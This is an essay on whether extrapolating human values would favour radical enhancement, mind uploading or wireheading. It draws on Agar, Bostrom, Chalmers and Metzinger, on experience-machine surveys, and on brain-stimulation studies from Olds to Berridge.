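Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who opposes radical enhancement, rejects the comparison with growing up in *Humanity's End* (2010). He describes a ten-year-old, Johnny, who loves model aeroplanes and a girl called Mandy who loves them too. Thirty years later, Johnny will probably care about neither Mandy nor the aeroplanes. This is no tragedy for a child, but Agar thinks that adults' lasting interests and attachments make them who they are. If an adult's intelligence grew as much as a child's does on the way to adulthood,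 he might lose interest in his marriage as Johnny loses interest in aeroplanes.

Bostrom accepts that commitments can be a good reason to stay human. If Bloggs is devoted to his wife and she badly wants him not to become posthuman, the change might be bad for him overall. But he thinks most people could keep their commitments, and that greater powers would often help them do so. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, worries that enhanced people might still be able to keep their commitments but no longer want to. He suspects most parents would find the prospect of no longer caring about their children as chilling as being unable to protect them. Extrapolating the parents' values could correct this fear as a factual mistake only if they were wrong about what would happen.

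Someone who cares only that good lives exist, no matter whose they are, could accept a future in which everyone now alive has died and posthumans with no connection to them have taken their place.

### Moving a mind to a computer

Chalmers describes three ways to upload a mind. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, examine it layer by layer and run a computer model of its neurons and their connections. In nondestructive uploading, a scanner collects the same information and leaves the brain intact. In gradual uploading, a tiny robot attaches itself to one neuron, learns to imitate it and takes its place. The process repeats until no original neurons remain.

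Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be conscious. Biological theorists think only living things can be conscious, while functionalists think any system with the right causal organisation can be, whatever it is made of. Chalmers leans towards functionalism, partly because nobody can explain how neurons produce consciousness, any more than how computer chips could. To support it, he imagines a gradual upload in which each new part sends exactly the signals the old one would have sent. The person behaves as before and still says she is conscious. Her consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade or stay. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or an even smaller part, would have ended it. If it faded, she might be seeing in black and white while sincerely describing the colours of a sunset. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a conscious mind could be so wrong about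 its own experience, and concludes that her consciousness would probably stay.

Agar thinks she could be wrong in this way. People with Alzheimer's tend to notice what they have lost only when they fail at something they used to do. Someone whose implants did everything her neurons had done would never fail, so she might not notice her mind shrinking. This makes fading easier to imagine, but it does not explain why an exact functional substitute would remove any experience.

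Even if an upload is conscious, it might not be the person who was uploaded. Suppose that technicians upload Dave without destroying his brain. There are now two conscious beings, and most people would say that the one with Dave's body is Dave and the other is a copy. If the copy is not Dave while his brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could make it Dave. But suppose instead that the technicians replace 1% of his brain each month for a hundred months. No single replacement seems enough to kill him, so he seems to survive them all. Speeding up the process from months to seconds does not seem to make a difference in principle, and the fastest version is destructive uploading, so he would seem to survive that too.

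Chalmers is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual uploading, but would hesitate before having his brain destroyed. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* also argues for the gradual method specifically. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 professional philosophers about a teletransporter that rebuilds people from new matter. Of these, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that people would survive it, and 31% accepted or leaned towards the view that it would kill them.

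### A mistake that nobody would discover

Agar argues that doubts like these make uploading irrational. Suppose someone is 80% confident that uploads are conscious. If she uploads and is wrong, she dies. Agar thinks she may lose a great deal, because he expects medicine to offer very long and healthy biological lives before anyone can upload. If death counts as zero, an uploaded life would have to be more than 25% better than the biological life she could otherwise have, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Agar thinks it might not be, even if uploading made her a million times cleverer, because she has few desires that only such a mind could satisfy.

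In *Searle's Wager*, the philosopher Neil Levy replies that we cannot live by a rule against doing anything that might entail death, because it would forbid anything with even a tiny chance of death. But Agar's argument still has force if the chance is as high as 20%, which is far greater than the risks people usually accept.

The danger is worse if everyone uploads at once. If eight billion people each took an independent 20% risk, as with a dangerous operation, about 1.6 billion would die. But if computers of this kind cannot be conscious, all eight billion would die. The machines would still behave like people and say they felt fine, but nobody would be left to discover the mistake. If the uploads were conscious but were not the people they replaced, everyone would still have died, though their successors might live well. Parfit would regard this as much less bad, because he thought psychological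 continuity can matter even without identity.

People who knew all the relevant facts would know whether uploads were conscious, so a correct extrapolation could not recommend uploading because of a mistake about this. Discussions of posthuman outcomes can therefore assume that the extrapolation has settled the question. But in practice, settling it could be extremely difficult. Chalmers thinks that complete physical knowledge of a system may not tell us what it experiences, and we have no "consciousness meter". A machine carrying out the extrapolation might have to predict what people would want if they knew whether uploads were conscious, without having that information itself.

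Predicting what people would believe after living among uploads would be easier than determining whether uploads are conscious. Chalmers expects that once people have partly uploaded friends and relatives who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that these friends and relatives are conscious. People would probably believe this whether or not it was true. Under CEV's "grown up farther together" clause, the modelled people might spend centuries among uploads, but their eventual agreement would not show that the uploads were conscious.

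### Values that belong to a species

Agar also has an objection that would apply even if uploading worked perfectly. In *Humanity's End* he defends species-relativism, the view that members of one species can rightly value experiences that have no value for members of another. He welcomes enhancement up to roughly the best that humans can now achieve, but thinks that going far beyond it would make people lose much of what they rightly value. In reply to a similar worry, Bostrom says that someone who has learned to enjoy Schoenberg can still delight in folk songs. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, sides with Agar, pointing out that few humans share chimpanzees' enjoyment of picking lice out of one another's hair.

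Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, doubts that belonging to a species adds much to Agar's argument. Human values vary widely, and not everyone values remaining human. Many people seem to resent their limits, especially ageing. Bostrom makes the related point that people's need for sleep gives them good reason to sleep, but no reason to keep needing it. Their attachment to their children is different, since most parents do not want to lose it even if they would not miss it afterwards.

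Species-relativism also raises a problem for extrapolation, even if some of Agar's other claims are wrong. An idealised person who knew and thought enough to judge a posthuman life might already be posthuman by Bostrom's definition. If values are relative to species, her approval would show only that the life was good for beings like her, not for the humans she was advising.

### Choosing a life by standards one does not yet have

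L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes the same difficulty without appealing to differences between species. As Blackford explains, Paul calls an experience transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it and it changes the standards she judges it by. Before the change she cannot fully know what she is choosing, and afterwards she may approve only because her standards have changed. Bostrom's essay opens with the philosopher George Berkeley's guess that anyone who had been an angel for an hour would return to even the best human life with loathing. As with a month of bliss, it would be unclear whether the hour had improved the person's judgment or only changed it.

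Edna Ullmann-Margalit discussed the problem in *Big Decisions* (2006), which covers conversion as well as parenthood. She tells of a man who put off having children because he did not want to become as boring as his friends had when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became boring in the same way and was happy. He had predicted the change correctly. He disliked it beforehand and liked it afterwards, and both attitudes were consistent with the values he held at the time.

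Blackford replies that people make transformative choices all the time, and that many already value being open to changes in their values. Drawing on Agnes Callard's work, he distinguishes aspiration from adventure. A medical student aspires to become something she has seen in other people, whereas a young traveller who sets out to "find herself" has no definite goal. The first people to enhance themselves radically would be on an adventure, because they would have nobody to imitate. Blackford therefore recommends moderate steps, with time between them to assess the results. This would help with individual choices, but later generations would assess the results by standards that earlier steps had changed.

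Paul suggests that people can choose a new life to discover what it is like and who they would become, without having to predict whether they will enjoy it. Someone might reasonably become a parent or accept a new sense for this reason. It is a much riskier reason for uploading, because if the upload is not conscious, nobody will discover anything.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a chooser should combine the values of her past, present and future selves in a weighted average. Suppose a woman now rates a human life at 60 and a posthuman life at 20, but would rate the posthuman life at 90 once she was living it. If we ignore her past selves, staying human scores 60, because her values would not change. Becoming posthuman scores 55 if her present and later selves count equally, so she should stay human. If the later self has more than about 57% of the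 weight, she should become posthuman. If she weighted her selves by how long they lasted, a posthuman life of thousands of years would almost always score higher.

This clarifies what people who disagree about such a choice may be disagreeing about, but it doesn't supply the weights. It is also unclear whether a posthuman's 90 and a human's 60 are on the same scale. The captive brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might also rate his new life a 90.

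### If nothing replaced human life

Extrapolating human values might even lead to the conclusion that no one should exist after us. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) presents a thought experiment, not a prediction, about a superintelligence that respects human values and knows far more about human minds than we do. He does not assume moral realism. The machine tries to make our own intuitions consistent, which is a kind of value extrapolation, and concludes that it would be best for all future self-conscious beings on Earth not to exist. Anti-natalists, who think it bad to bring new people into existence, generally want people to stop having children and do not want to kill anyone.

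The machine first finds that suffering and frustration are much more common than creatures realise, and that bad experiences outweigh good ones in almost every biological life. Metzinger accepts that this might be false. The elderly patients in Bostrom's study wanted to go on living, though Metzinger would attribute this to "existence bias", an evolved craving that makes people do almost anything to stay alive. This plausibly explains some of their choices. But if neither people's choices nor their reports can count in favour of life, the machine needs another way to measure how good or bad experiences are, and Metzinger doesn't say what that would be.

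The next step in the argument is to infer from the special urgency of suffering that people value preventing it more than creating happiness. A nurse will help a screaming patient before she entertains a cheerful one, but this does not show that happiness can never make up for pain, since many women willingly go through a painful birth to have a child. If preventing suffering had absolute priority, a single pinprick would make a world of billions of happy people worse than an empty one. If it had only some extra weight, the argument's conclusion would depend on how much suffering there was.

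Another premise of the machine's argument is that nobody can suffer from not existing. This is true, but nobody who doesn't exist can enjoy the absence of pain either. If the absence of pain is good even when nobody exists to enjoy it, we would expect the absence of joy to be bad even when nobody exists to miss it. Someone who denies this needs a separate reason for treating pain and joy differently.

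Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, has some sympathy for the idea of existence bias, but thinks that counting only good and bad experiences leaves out people's goals and what gives their lives meaning. He also doubts that there is one correct way to teach ethics to a machine. A machine that inferred our values from our choices would never conclude that we were biased towards existing. One that worked out what better-informed and more consistent people would want might conclude this, but there are many ways to make a person consistent. Someone who wants both to live and to avoid suffering could give up the wish to live or accept some suffering, and calling the wish to live a bias assumes that she should give it up.

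The machine's conclusion also depends on the "current environment", which a superintelligence could change. Metzinger suggests that it might redesign human brains to make people's lives worth living. He objects that wild animals would still suffer, but human extinction alone would not help them and would remove the only creatures that might. Bostrom's imagined posthuman spends some of her time working to reduce wild animals' suffering. Metzinger's premises therefore support extinction only if preventing suffering has nearly absolute priority, or if the machine cannot make lives much better.

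### Experiences that are neither good nor bad

Metzinger also suggests that AI might help people "transcend the dichotomy of pleasure and pain altogether" and live in a selfless awareness without choice. Bostrom similarly expects posthumans could have emotions and states of mind that human brains cannot produce. He compares us to children who cannot understand why adults make such a fuss about romantic love, and thinks we would recognise some of the new states as extremely valuable if we came to know them.

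However, other new states might be neither good nor bad in any sense we recognise. A mind might have vivid experiences without enjoying, disliking or wanting anything. We could not easily tell whether these experiences had no value, or were good or terrible in some way beyond our understanding. The comparison with children helps only a little, because adult love contains warmth and longing, which children already know. If the experiences had no value, a galaxy full of such minds would be worth no more than an empty one. Replacing humanity with them would then be as great a loss as extinction, even if nobody suffered and the new minds were very active.

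Asking someone who had shared the experiences might not settle the matter. If she approved of them at the time, they were not entirely neutral to her. If she approved only after returning to ordinary life, she would again be judging by ordinary standards.

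## Experiments on what people say they would choose

Many of the arguments about wireheading, merging and posthuman life rest on guesses about what people want. Nozick guessed that we would refuse the experience machine, and Bostrom that we could grow into posthuman lives and be glad of it. Philosophers and psychologists have since tested some of these guesses by asking volunteers what they would choose in imaginary cases. The answers are the present judgments that an extrapolation would start from. If a volunteer refuses the machine only because she is afraid it will break, better information would remove her reason. Researchers can discover this with a good experiment, but they can't learn what she would choose after correcting all her mistakes and thinking for a thousand years.

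### Asking people whether they would leave

In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question. He asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine that a stranger tells them they have spent their whole lives in an experience machine and offers to unplug them. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose to leave when told nothing about their real lives, 13% when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

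De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call an irrational preference for keeping things as they are status quo bias. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) gives everyday examples. In one, researchers rewarded students at random with a mug or a chocolate bar, and only about 10% accepted an offer to swap. In another, two groups of electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of each group preferred the combination that the researchers had labelled as their present one, and only 6% preferred the other group's.

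Half of the students in the Monaco group chose to stay, which neither a love of reality nor a love of pleasure explains. Nozick would have expected them to leave because they would gain contact with reality. A hedonist would have expected the same because a millionaire artist presumably has a more pleasant life than a student. However, *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) gives the size of each group as 24, so the 54% and the 50% differ by one person.

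De Brigard's version also keeps the bias but reverses its direction. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that it makes the machine the status quo, so the bias favours staying in, and the students who chose reality did so despite it. When another researcher put Nozick's original question to students in New Zealand, 84% chose reality, compared with 54% in De Brigard's version. If the bias was equally strong in both groups, about 69% would choose reality without it, halfway between the two figures. This estimate is crude because the students and the stories were different, but it suggests that the reversal weakens Nozick's prediction without overturning it.

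Some people may have had a good reason to stay, since leaving the machine would mean losing everyone they knew. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that relationships play a different role in De Brigard's stories than in Nozick's. In 2011 Smith ran his own version on a more varied group from two countries and stressed that people who left would have to start their lives over. 71% stayed, compared with 59% in a similar version by De Brigard.

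Weijers later tested the effect of relationships on the choices of Americans recruited online. In his scenario, set in 2062, participants could permanently enter a machine and meet enhanced versions of their favourite people there. Of 140 participants, 42% said they should accept. He told another 101 that their family, friends and dependants had all entered their own machines and could no longer be reached. Of these, 68% said they should accept. The difference supports the suspicion that many people refuse bliss because of their ties to others.

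An extrapolation meant to remove status quo bias would therefore need to distinguish it from loyalty. Someone who keeps a mug out of habit would lose nothing by swapping it, but a man who will not leave his wife for a more charming simulation of her may be making no mistake. A survey that records only who stayed cannot separate the two cases. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) restates the case against Nozick and adds risk aversion as another explanation for people's refusal to plug in to the experience machine. He also cites people who find meaning and fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life. Their experience is weak evidence about the machine, though, because they meet real people in Second Life and can log off.

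### A stranger called Boris

Dan Weijers tried to remove the biases instead of reversing them. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), he had first-year philosophy and marketing students each read one of seven stories. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 16% chose the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused gave reasons that contradicted the terms of the thought experiment, for example that the machine might not work properly. Another 9% refused because they thought coming out every two years would be depressing.

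The story that Weijers considered least biased concerns a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine without ever noticing the switches between it and reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now spend the rest of his life in either the machine or reality, and he will not remember choosing. In the story, the reader has also tried a machine and found it vastly more enjoyable and varied than ordinary life, though it still included grief and difficult goals and seemed completely real. The students were asked what the best thing for Boris to do for himself was, leaving aside the effects on anyone else, and about 55% chose the machine.

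Weijers compared the intermediate stories to estimate how much each change mattered. Removing distractions from Nozick's case, while still asking people about themselves, raised support for the machine by about 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger added about 12 more, and saying that he had already spent equal time in the machine and in reality added about another 12. Even on these figures, status quo bias in the strict sense accounts for less than a third of the difference. An earlier test found a similar gap, with 60% of 124 students choosing the machine for a stranger with a divided history and 48% of 93 choosing it for a stranger without one.

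Weijers asked about a stranger because people should judge more rationally when less is at stake for them. But they also know less about what a stranger cares about. A woman might recommend the machine to Boris because she knows only that he is unhappy, but refuse it herself because she also thinks of her children and her half-finished book.

Weijers concluded that the Boris story gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters. Rowland thinks even this concedes too much to hedonists. Boris would be much happier in the machine, so people who choose it for him may still value reality but think that this much pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either life, and put it to 81 people recruited online. Of these, 73 chose reality and 8 chose the machine. Seven of the eight gave explanations suggesting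 that they had ticked the wrong box or still thought the machine was safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects strongly to this study because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland's reply is fair: people who thought so would have ticked the two boxes about equally often, and when participants explained their answers, only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference. A better objection is that Boris gives up nothing by living in reality in this version. Someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should still choose reality for him, because the 5% chance that something else matters breaks the tie.

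The two results are compatible. Most people think reality counts for something, and about half would give it up on a stranger's behalf for a vastly more enjoyable life. Nozick's case against hedonism requires only that reality count for something, so it holds up fairly well. His prediction that people would refuse to plug in is much less well supported, because it also requires that pleasure cannot outweigh reality. Nobody has yet offered Boris twice the pleasure, then ten times, then a hundred times, to see whether support for the machine levels off. Such a study would help show whether people think pleasure can replace their other values without limit.

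### Pills and pure pleasure

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29% of participants accepted the machine in a short version of Nozick's case, whereas 53% accepted a pill that provided the pleasant experiences instead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the pill raises a different question, because it changes how people feel, much as amphetamines do, but they still see the world as it is. They give up only the fit between their feelings and their circumstances.

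That makes the pill a poor test of Nozick's argument but a better test of attitudes to mild wireheading. A small majority accepted the pill, so many people who refuse the machine may object less to artificial pleasure than to leaving everything else behind to get it. Some of the difference may also arise simply because pills are familiar and tanks with electrodes are not.

The share of people who choose artificial pleasure varies enormously with the question:

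| Study | People asked | What they had to decide | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowland | 81 | Boris's future, with equal happiness either way | 10% |
| Weijers, 2014 | 79 | Nozick's original case | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | – | A short version of Nozick's case | 29% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 140 | Their own future in 2062 | 42% |
| De Brigard | 24 | Whether to stay in, knowing nothing about real life | 46% |
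| Hindriks and Douven | – | A pill instead of a machine | 53% |
| Weijers, 2014 | 77 | Boris's future, with the machine far happier | 55% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 101 | Their own future, after family and friends have gone | 68% |
| De Brigard | 24 | Whether to stay in, when real life is prison | 87% |

None of these questions offers pleasure alone. Boris would have adventures, setbacks and what felt like achievements, and he might spend his time in the machine pursuing truth or beauty. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, argues that people who accept such a life for him are therefore not endorsing hedonism. She asked instead about a machine that gives only pleasure, the closest of them all to hedonium, and found that people widely rejected it. Her result suggests that the majorities in the lower half of the table would shrink if a designer began removing friends, stories and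 surroundings to save energy.

### Attitudes to mind uploading

People disagree about uploading partly because they disagree on a question of fact, whether the person survives it. PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from a large 2020 survey of philosophers, include a question about someone whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation. Of the 1,016 who answered, 27% accepted or leaned towards survival and 54% towards death. Yet 44% of those asked about personal identity favoured a psychological view, on which a person continues if her mind does. Some of them must doubt that an emulation would continue the same mind, or that it would have a mind at all. Asked whether some future AI systems would be conscious, 39% leaned towards yes and 27% towards no.

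The same philosophers were much less hostile to other departures from ordinary human life. Human genetic engineering seemed permissible to 64% and impermissible to 19%, and 45% said they would choose immortality, while 41% said they would not. This suggests that many who reject uploading do so because they fear it would kill them, not because they are especially attached to human biology. If so, a correct extrapolation could change their minds or confirm their refusal by establishing whether people survive uploading. Learning more facts would do less to settle a disagreement about whether reality matters more than pleasure.

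Michael Laakasuo and colleagues (2018) ran four studies with 952 participants for *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* They used a story about a scientist who transfers his mind out of his body, and measured how strongly people condemned the transfer. People who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, and those who cared more about purity, condemned it more. People who knew a lot of science fiction, and those who were more anxious about death, approved of it more.

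An extrapolation might treat disgust as an error and remove it, since how someone feels about sex has no obvious bearing on whether a computer can hold a mind, but the remaining judgments would not be neutral. Fear of death may distort people's approval of uploading as much as disgust distorts their condemnation, and science fiction readers may have learned about uploading or merely got used to the idea. Correcting only the influences that make people refuse would push the result towards acceptance. The participants were also judging whether someone else had acted wrongly, and a person can think uploading is permissible without wanting to do it.

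### Which changes people think they would survive

Parfit argued that many kinds of psychological links matter in survival. In *The Essential Moral Self*, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2014) found that most people rank some of these links far above others. In one of their five experiments, participants imagined a pill that permanently altered a single part of someone's mind, and judged how much it would change who the person was. They judged that altering moral traits would change the person most, more than lost memories, new tastes or changes in perception.

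This difficulty applies to extrapolation as well as to its results. An idealisation may transform someone's moral views while leaving her memories and tastes alone, and people regard moral changes as the most likely to turn her into somebody else. She might see her extrapolated self as a stranger even if it remembered her whole life. The direction of the change also matters. In a 2015 experiment, the philosopher Kevin Tobia told some people about a kind man who became cruel after a brain injury, and others about a cruel man who became kind. People were more inclined to say that the original man was gone if he had become cruel. But people judge what counts as an improvement by their present values, so someone who now despises a life of bliss would probably see a later self who craved it as a replacement, while an admirer of such a life would see that self as who she really was.

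A related study, *Death and the Self* (2018), bears on the argument for merging. If Parfit was right, people who stop believing in a lasting self should care less about their own deaths. Nichols, Strohminger and two colleagues tested this by comparing Tibetan Buddhist monastics, whose doctrine denies a lasting self, with lay Buddhists, Hindus and Westerners. The monastics denied most strongly that the self continues, but to the researchers' surprise, they were also the most afraid of death. They were less willing to give up a slightly longer life so that somebody else could live longer.

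A single comparison of groups cannot show that the doctrine causes the fear. Monastics may think about death more often than other people do, and someone can learn a doctrine, and even teach it, without absorbing it. Monastics may also hope to overcome their fear, in which case an extrapolation that made them more the people they wished to be would remove it. Still, the result supports Johnston's suspicion that people's concern for themselves does not rest on a theory of the self. It also counts against expecting people to welcome a merger once they have understood Parfit.

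### How well people predict their own values

People asked about the experience machine are partly predicting what they would go on wanting. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, which suggest that people underestimate how much they will change. They asked some participants how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others how much they expected them to change in the next ten. At every age, people remembered more change than those ten years younger expected. In another study, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but others would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier.

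The main weakness is that the researchers compared predictions with memories, which may exaggerate change. The forty-year-olds were also different people from the thirty-year-olds and had lived through different decades. For personality, the researchers could compare their figures with a survey that had measured the same people twice. The comparison suggested that people had predicted too little change. The researchers had no such check for values.

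A sensible person may also predict no change even when she is certain that she will change. Suppose she rates the importance of tradition at 4 on a seven-point scale, and thinks it equally likely that in ten years she will rate it at 2 or at 6. Her best single forecast is the average, 4, so the researchers would record a predicted change of zero. Ten years later, she would report a change of two points. Her answers would look like the illusion even though she made no error.

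If people do underestimate how much their values will change, their confidence that they would never want to be wireheaded deserves less trust. But it does not follow that they would come to want it. Over ten years, illness, fashion or a new job can change someone's values, and she might reject many of those changes if she reflected on them.

### Whether years of reflection change the answer

Professional philosophers have spent longer than almost anyone thinking about cases like these. In the survey reported by PhilPeople, 77% of 1,642 philosophers said that they would not enter the experience machine and 13% said that they would, close to the 16% of Weijers's students who accepted it. These answers may be only weak evidence that the refusal survives reflection, because most philosophers first met the machine in textbooks that present it as a refutation of hedonism, and some may be repeating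 what they learned. Philosophers also make simple errors about the case. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, described by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality gave reasons that ignored or embellished the terms of the story, compared with 39% of laypeople. The philosophers' answers to different versions of the case were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople's.

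A more direct experiment would ask people what they would choose before and after they spent some months studying the best arguments from each side, and would vary the order of the arguments. If everyone's answers moved in the same direction regardless of the order, that would be some evidence about where short extrapolations lead. The experiment still couldn't test whether feeling perfect bliss would change people's minds, as Dai thought it might, because nobody can yet give volunteers that experience.

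## Evidence from brain stimulation and from unusual minds

Rats and a few patients have come part of the way towards perfect bliss by controlling electrodes in their own brains. Other people have temporarily lost their ordinary sense of self, and at least one pair of twins has brains joined by living tissue. No one has uploaded a human mind, so posthuman conversion has no comparable cases.

### Rats that pressed for current

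Olds and Milner made their discovery because an electrode missed its target. In a 1956 article quoted on HedWeb's *James Olds* page, Olds described giving a rat's brain a mild shock whenever the animal entered one corner of a box. The rat kept going back. Olds then deprived it of food for a day and put it on a T-shaped platform with food at the end of each arm. The rat learned to run to a point halfway along one arm, where it received the shock, and never went on to the food.

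In the 1954 experiment, 15 rats could stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. Olds and Milner counted the 30-second intervals in which a rat pressed it at least once. According to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed the lever in 75–92% of the intervals when the current was on and in 6–21% when it was off. Two rats with electrodes elsewhere never pressed it when the current was on but did so in 21–31% of the intervals when it was off, so they probably disliked the stimulation.

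Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported that rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains up to 7,000 times an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Rats would also cross a grid that shocked their feet to reach a lever, and they put up with more pain for the current than rats that had not eaten for a day would for food. To test whether the small box simply made them press compulsively, Olds trained hungry rats to run through a maze for the current. Their first run of the day, before they had received any stimulation, took over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth, so they evidently remembered the reward and went looking for it.

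But rats with electrodes further forward slowed down considerably if they could press all day. One of them, with an electrode in the septal area, pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had one hour or 24. When Olds turned off the current for the first rat he tested with a lever, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. The experiments show that stimulation at some sites can outweigh hunger and pain, but they don't show how it felt.

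### Robert Heath's patients

Human patients could describe what they felt. At Tulane University in New Orleans, the psychiatrist Robert Heath led three decades of research on electrical brain stimulation in about 100 patients, according to *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*. His best-known subject, B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy and repeated hospital admissions for suicidal depression. B-19 pressed the button to stimulate his brain about 1,500 times in a three-hour session, or about once every seven seconds, according to *Robert Heath*, which quotes the original report. He protested vigorously when the experimenters disconnected him.

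Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, reported that the stimulation gave their patient, B-19, pleasure, euphoria, confidence and sexual motivation. They used these effects to try to make him heterosexual, and arranged for him to have sex with a prostitute. This was an abuse of a vulnerable patient. His homosexuality was not an illness, although the American Psychiatric Association's manual then listed it as a "sexual deviation", as Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* notes. He reportedly consented, but he was suicidal and in the care of the people experimenting on him, so he was in a poor position to refuse. According to The Independent's *The man who fried gay people’s brains*, Heath also tested a "brainwashing" drug on a prisoner for the CIA, which he denied for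 decades.

The abuse also makes the evidence less reliable. The researchers wanted the stimulation to work, judged its success themselves, and held power over the man whose feelings they were reporting. B-19 was also depressed, and people may press far more often to relieve misery than to add to ordinary happiness. Heath told interviewers that people did not stimulate themselves constantly as long as they felt good, and that the current had a big effect only when they were depressed. He also concluded in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, his 1963 paper on two patients, that people will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

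### The woman who asked others to take the control away

A later case shows how heavily a person can use brain stimulation without approving of it. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays sensory signals. Her doctors had implanted it to treat chronic pain, but she found that it also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she used the stimulator all day, neglecting her family and her personal hygiene, and developed a chronic ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. She tampered with the device to strengthen the stimulation, although it disturbed her heartbeat. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report at length.

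At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. Over two years, her use became associated with anxiety attacks, a feeling of detachment from herself and almost complete inactivity. Portenoy and colleagues also found that the current weakened the left side of her body, impaired her verbal abilities and raised her stress hormone levels, though it improved her visual and spatial processing.

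An AI would infer that she valued stimulation above almost everything else if it looked at how often she turned the dial, but that she wanted to be rid of it if it looked only at her requests for help. Neither behaviour settles what she would have wanted after careful reflection. But her requests for help are strong evidence that she did not simply endorse her use of the dial, and an AI that ignored them when extrapolating her values would treat a compulsion as a preference.

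### How wanting came apart from liking

Pressing a button might not even show that someone enjoys the result. In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, produced the pleasure of rewards. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recount how taste experiments changed their minds. Babies and rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can use these expressions as a sign of liking. Berridge expected drugs that block dopamine to make rats lick their lips less at sweet tastes, but the drugs made no difference.

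Berridge and his colleagues then studied rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. Yet they licked their lips as much as normal rats when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly without showing any more liking for it. Berridge concluded that dopamine drives "wanting", a pull towards a reward that need not involve conscious desire or pleasure.

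Studies of people support the distinction. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, give normal ratings to milkshakes even when they are too apathetic to seek them out. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. They said both were worthless but pressed the cocaine button more.

Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, made rats seek out pain. Whenever a rat came near a metal rod that delivered electric shocks, they used light to activate certain neurons in its amygdala, a region that helps give things motivational importance. Untreated rats touched the rod about three times on the first day and then learned to avoid it. The treated rats kept taking about 14 shocks a day and climbed over a barrier to reach the rod. When the researchers turned off the light, most of the attraction disappeared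 at once.

Some of the treated rats made no effort to obtain the light on its own, yet they sought out the rod almost as much as the others. This suggests that they weren't putting up with the shocks just because the light felt good. In earlier work with the same method, rats that received the light with sugar ignored cocaine, and rats that received it with cocaine ignored sugar. How strongly the rats pursued something depended on what the experimenters had paired with the light, so it was a poor guide to how good the thing was for them.

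In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) suspects that the early reward electrodes mostly produced wanting and may have caused little pleasure. Pleasure seems to depend on a few small "hedonic hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat and probably about a cubic centimetre in a person. Opioids and some other chemicals injected there can double or triple a rat's liking reactions, but dopamine cannot. He may not be right about every electrode, since B-19 reported euphoria and Portenoy's patient reported erotic pleasure. The liking reactions are also facial expressions, and a rat might feel something that its face does not show.

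Electrodes can also produce new desires for ordinary things. Berridge mentions a man in Germany who, when doctors first switched on his electrode, realised that he was in Cologne and had never seen its famous cathedral. He went the day after his operation. A woman with an electrode at a different site reportedly fell in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. Most of us would trust the wish to see the cathedral more because we know it is a sensible thing to want, even though both wishes arose in much the same way.

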